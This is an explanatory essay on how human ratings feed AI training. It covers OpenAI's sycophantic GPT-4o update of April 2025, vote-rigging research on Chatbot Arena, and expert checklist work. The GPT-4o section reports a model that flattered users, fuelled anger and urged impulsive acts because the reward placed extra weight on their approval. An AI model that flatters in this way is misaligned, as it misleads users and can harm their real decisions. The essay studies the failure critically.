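Users may also lose some privacy. Cox (2026) reports in *Inside 'Project Lily'* that people read ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models, and that some of these chats contain sensitive personal information. Users who suspect that rating a conversation will draw attention to it have a reason not to rate embarrassing ones. The company would then get less feedback on health or relationships than on recipes, even if every rating it received was honest.

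### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model most people then used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One change added thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as an extra reward signal. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes user feedback probably made this worse, because it can favor agreeable answers.

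A small increase in a feedback signal's weight can turn it from harmless to damaging. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, while users' clicks score the flattering answer 2 points higher. If the primary signal has a weight of 0.8 and the clicks have 0.2, the candid answer scores higher by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer scores higher by 0.2, and training pushes the model toward flattery. These numbers are only illustrative, since OpenAI hasn't published the real weights.

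The new model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the tests the company used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called wrong.

The company then promised to let concerns about a model's behavior block a release even when user tests look good, to add tests for sycophancy, and to give more weight to expert testers. It also planned a trial phase for volunteers. In its first account, published while it was still working on fixes, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would now "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction".

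### Liking an answer and benefiting from it

Paying users for honest ratings would probably have changed little, because people who pressed thumbs-up after a flattering answer may well have liked it. Nobody lost anything by rewarding flattery, but in some ways this feedback was closer to what economists want than most rating data. Users asked their own questions and rated the answers they received. OpenAI also looked at how people used the new model, so its evidence covered what they did as well as what they said.

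The more likely problem is that users rated answers before they knew how things would turn out. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to quit their job that afternoon may be delighted when it applauds the idea, then regret quitting three months later when their savings run out. Their thumbs-up truthfully reported how they felt about the answer, but the developer needs to know whether the advice was good. Asking the same person again after three months would come closer to measuring that. Late ratings also have drawbacks, since some users will have left, others will have forgotten the conversation, and good advice sometimes turns out badly.

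Stakes could still have helped if they had covered a longer period. For example, ChatGPT could have asked, "Should I answer you like this from now on?" and then followed the user's choice. Some people who enjoy praise once would decline a year of it. Others would accept, and no payment rule can settle whether a developer worried about impulsive decisions or emotional dependence should go along with them.

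The episode also doesn't prove that the clicks were to blame. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says each of the changes may have contributed. It doesn't report training a version with the other changes but without the new signal, which would have been the obvious way to check.

### Public voting sites

LMArena, formerly called Chatbot Arena, shows visitors two models' answers to their prompt, asks which is better, and uses the votes to rank the models. Visitors see both answers whichever they vote for, and one vote hardly affects the ranking, so they lose almost nothing by voting carelessly. The site hides the models' names until after the vote, which makes it harder to favor a particular company.

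The companies have much more at stake, because they can advertise a high rank. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) tested how easily someone could raise a model's rank with rigged votes. To avoid corrupting the live ranking, the researchers ran simulations based on about 1.7 million past votes for 129 models. They found that hundreds of new votes, less than 0.06 percent of the total, could improve a model's rank. They also tried several defenses and concluded that Chatbot Arena needed stronger ones.

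This shows that the ranking was vulnerable, not that anyone rigged it. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), the operators try to prevent manipulation by detecting malicious users, blocking bots, limiting votes from each IP address and filtering out duplicate prompts. But the paper warns that the site could make manipulation easier by telling companies when testing of their models begins and under which aliases.

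These safeguards make it harder for one person to cast many votes, but they don't ensure that voters read the answers. As with paid raters, votes based on length or a confident tone do more damage than random ones. A site could check for such votes by asking some voters to explain their choices, though fewer people would then vote.

Yupp, which opened to the public in June 2025, let visitors compare answers from more than 500 models and gave them credits for saying which they preferred. A flat reward for every vote, like a flat fee per comparison, gives people a reason to vote often but no reason to read the answers first.

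The service attracted 1.3 million users and sold the resulting preference data to AI companies, according to the newsletter Failory. TechCrunch's *Yupp.ai shuts down after raising $33M from a16z crypto's Chris Dixon* (2026) reported its closure on March 31, 2026. Failory attributes the closure to a change in the market, arguing that selling comparisons made sense in 2024 but no longer did by early 2026. That fits other evidence about what AI companies buy, but startups can fail for many reasons, and the closure doesn't show whether the votes were any good.

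### What companies still need people for

Human preferences are now one signal among several. In its 2025 account, OpenAI says the considerations behind its reward signals include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec, and whether users like it. A computer can check some of these directly, for example by running code, and an AI model can judge whether an answer follows written principles. OpenAI doesn't say what its primary reward signal consists of, so outsiders can't tell how much of the training depends on people's comparisons.

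Demand for simple rating work seems to have fallen. Business Insider reported in late 2025 that Scale AI, a large supplier of training data, had cut a team of contractors who did general work. Elon Musk's xAI had eliminated more than 500 data labelers while shifting toward specialists. But companies still hire many people. AITraining.jobs listed 4,968 openings on December 5, 2026, though these include jobs such as transcription and recording data for robots, so the figure is weak evidence of demand for preference ratings. The leaked documents that Cox described in September 2026 show that people were still reading users' chats to improve OpenAI's models.

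Many experts now write checklists instead of choosing between answers. A doctor might specify that a good reply to a question about a painkiller gives the maximum daily dose and warns against alcohol. A developer can then have an AI model grade thousands of answers against that list. If the doctor writes down the wrong dose, the model may reward the same mistake in every answer, whereas a rater who misjudges one comparison adds only one bad data point. The doctor's pay usually doesn't rise with the number of answers graded, so the developer has more reason to pay a second doctor to review each checklist than to review each comparison.

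Some of this work gives experts a new reason to answer falsely. Companies often want only tasks that their current model can't do, so they ask experts for prompts that make it fail. As models improve, such prompts become harder to find. One linguist who used to submit three or four checklists a week struggled to submit even one by late 2025. An expert can then gain by writing an ambiguous question or marking a correct answer as wrong. The developer can guard against this by having another expert answer the question without seeing the first expert's solution.

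Experts may also hesitate to teach a system that could replace them. In the survey by the Communications Workers of America, 36 percent of workers believed that they were training AI to do their own jobs, and 52 percent that they were training it to do other people's jobs. Yet even a selfish lawyer with that fear has reason to answer well. If 1,000 lawyers contribute, one lawyer's bad answers will barely delay the system, and a lawyer caught giving them would lose the job. This is true even if all the lawyers would prefer that nobody answered well.
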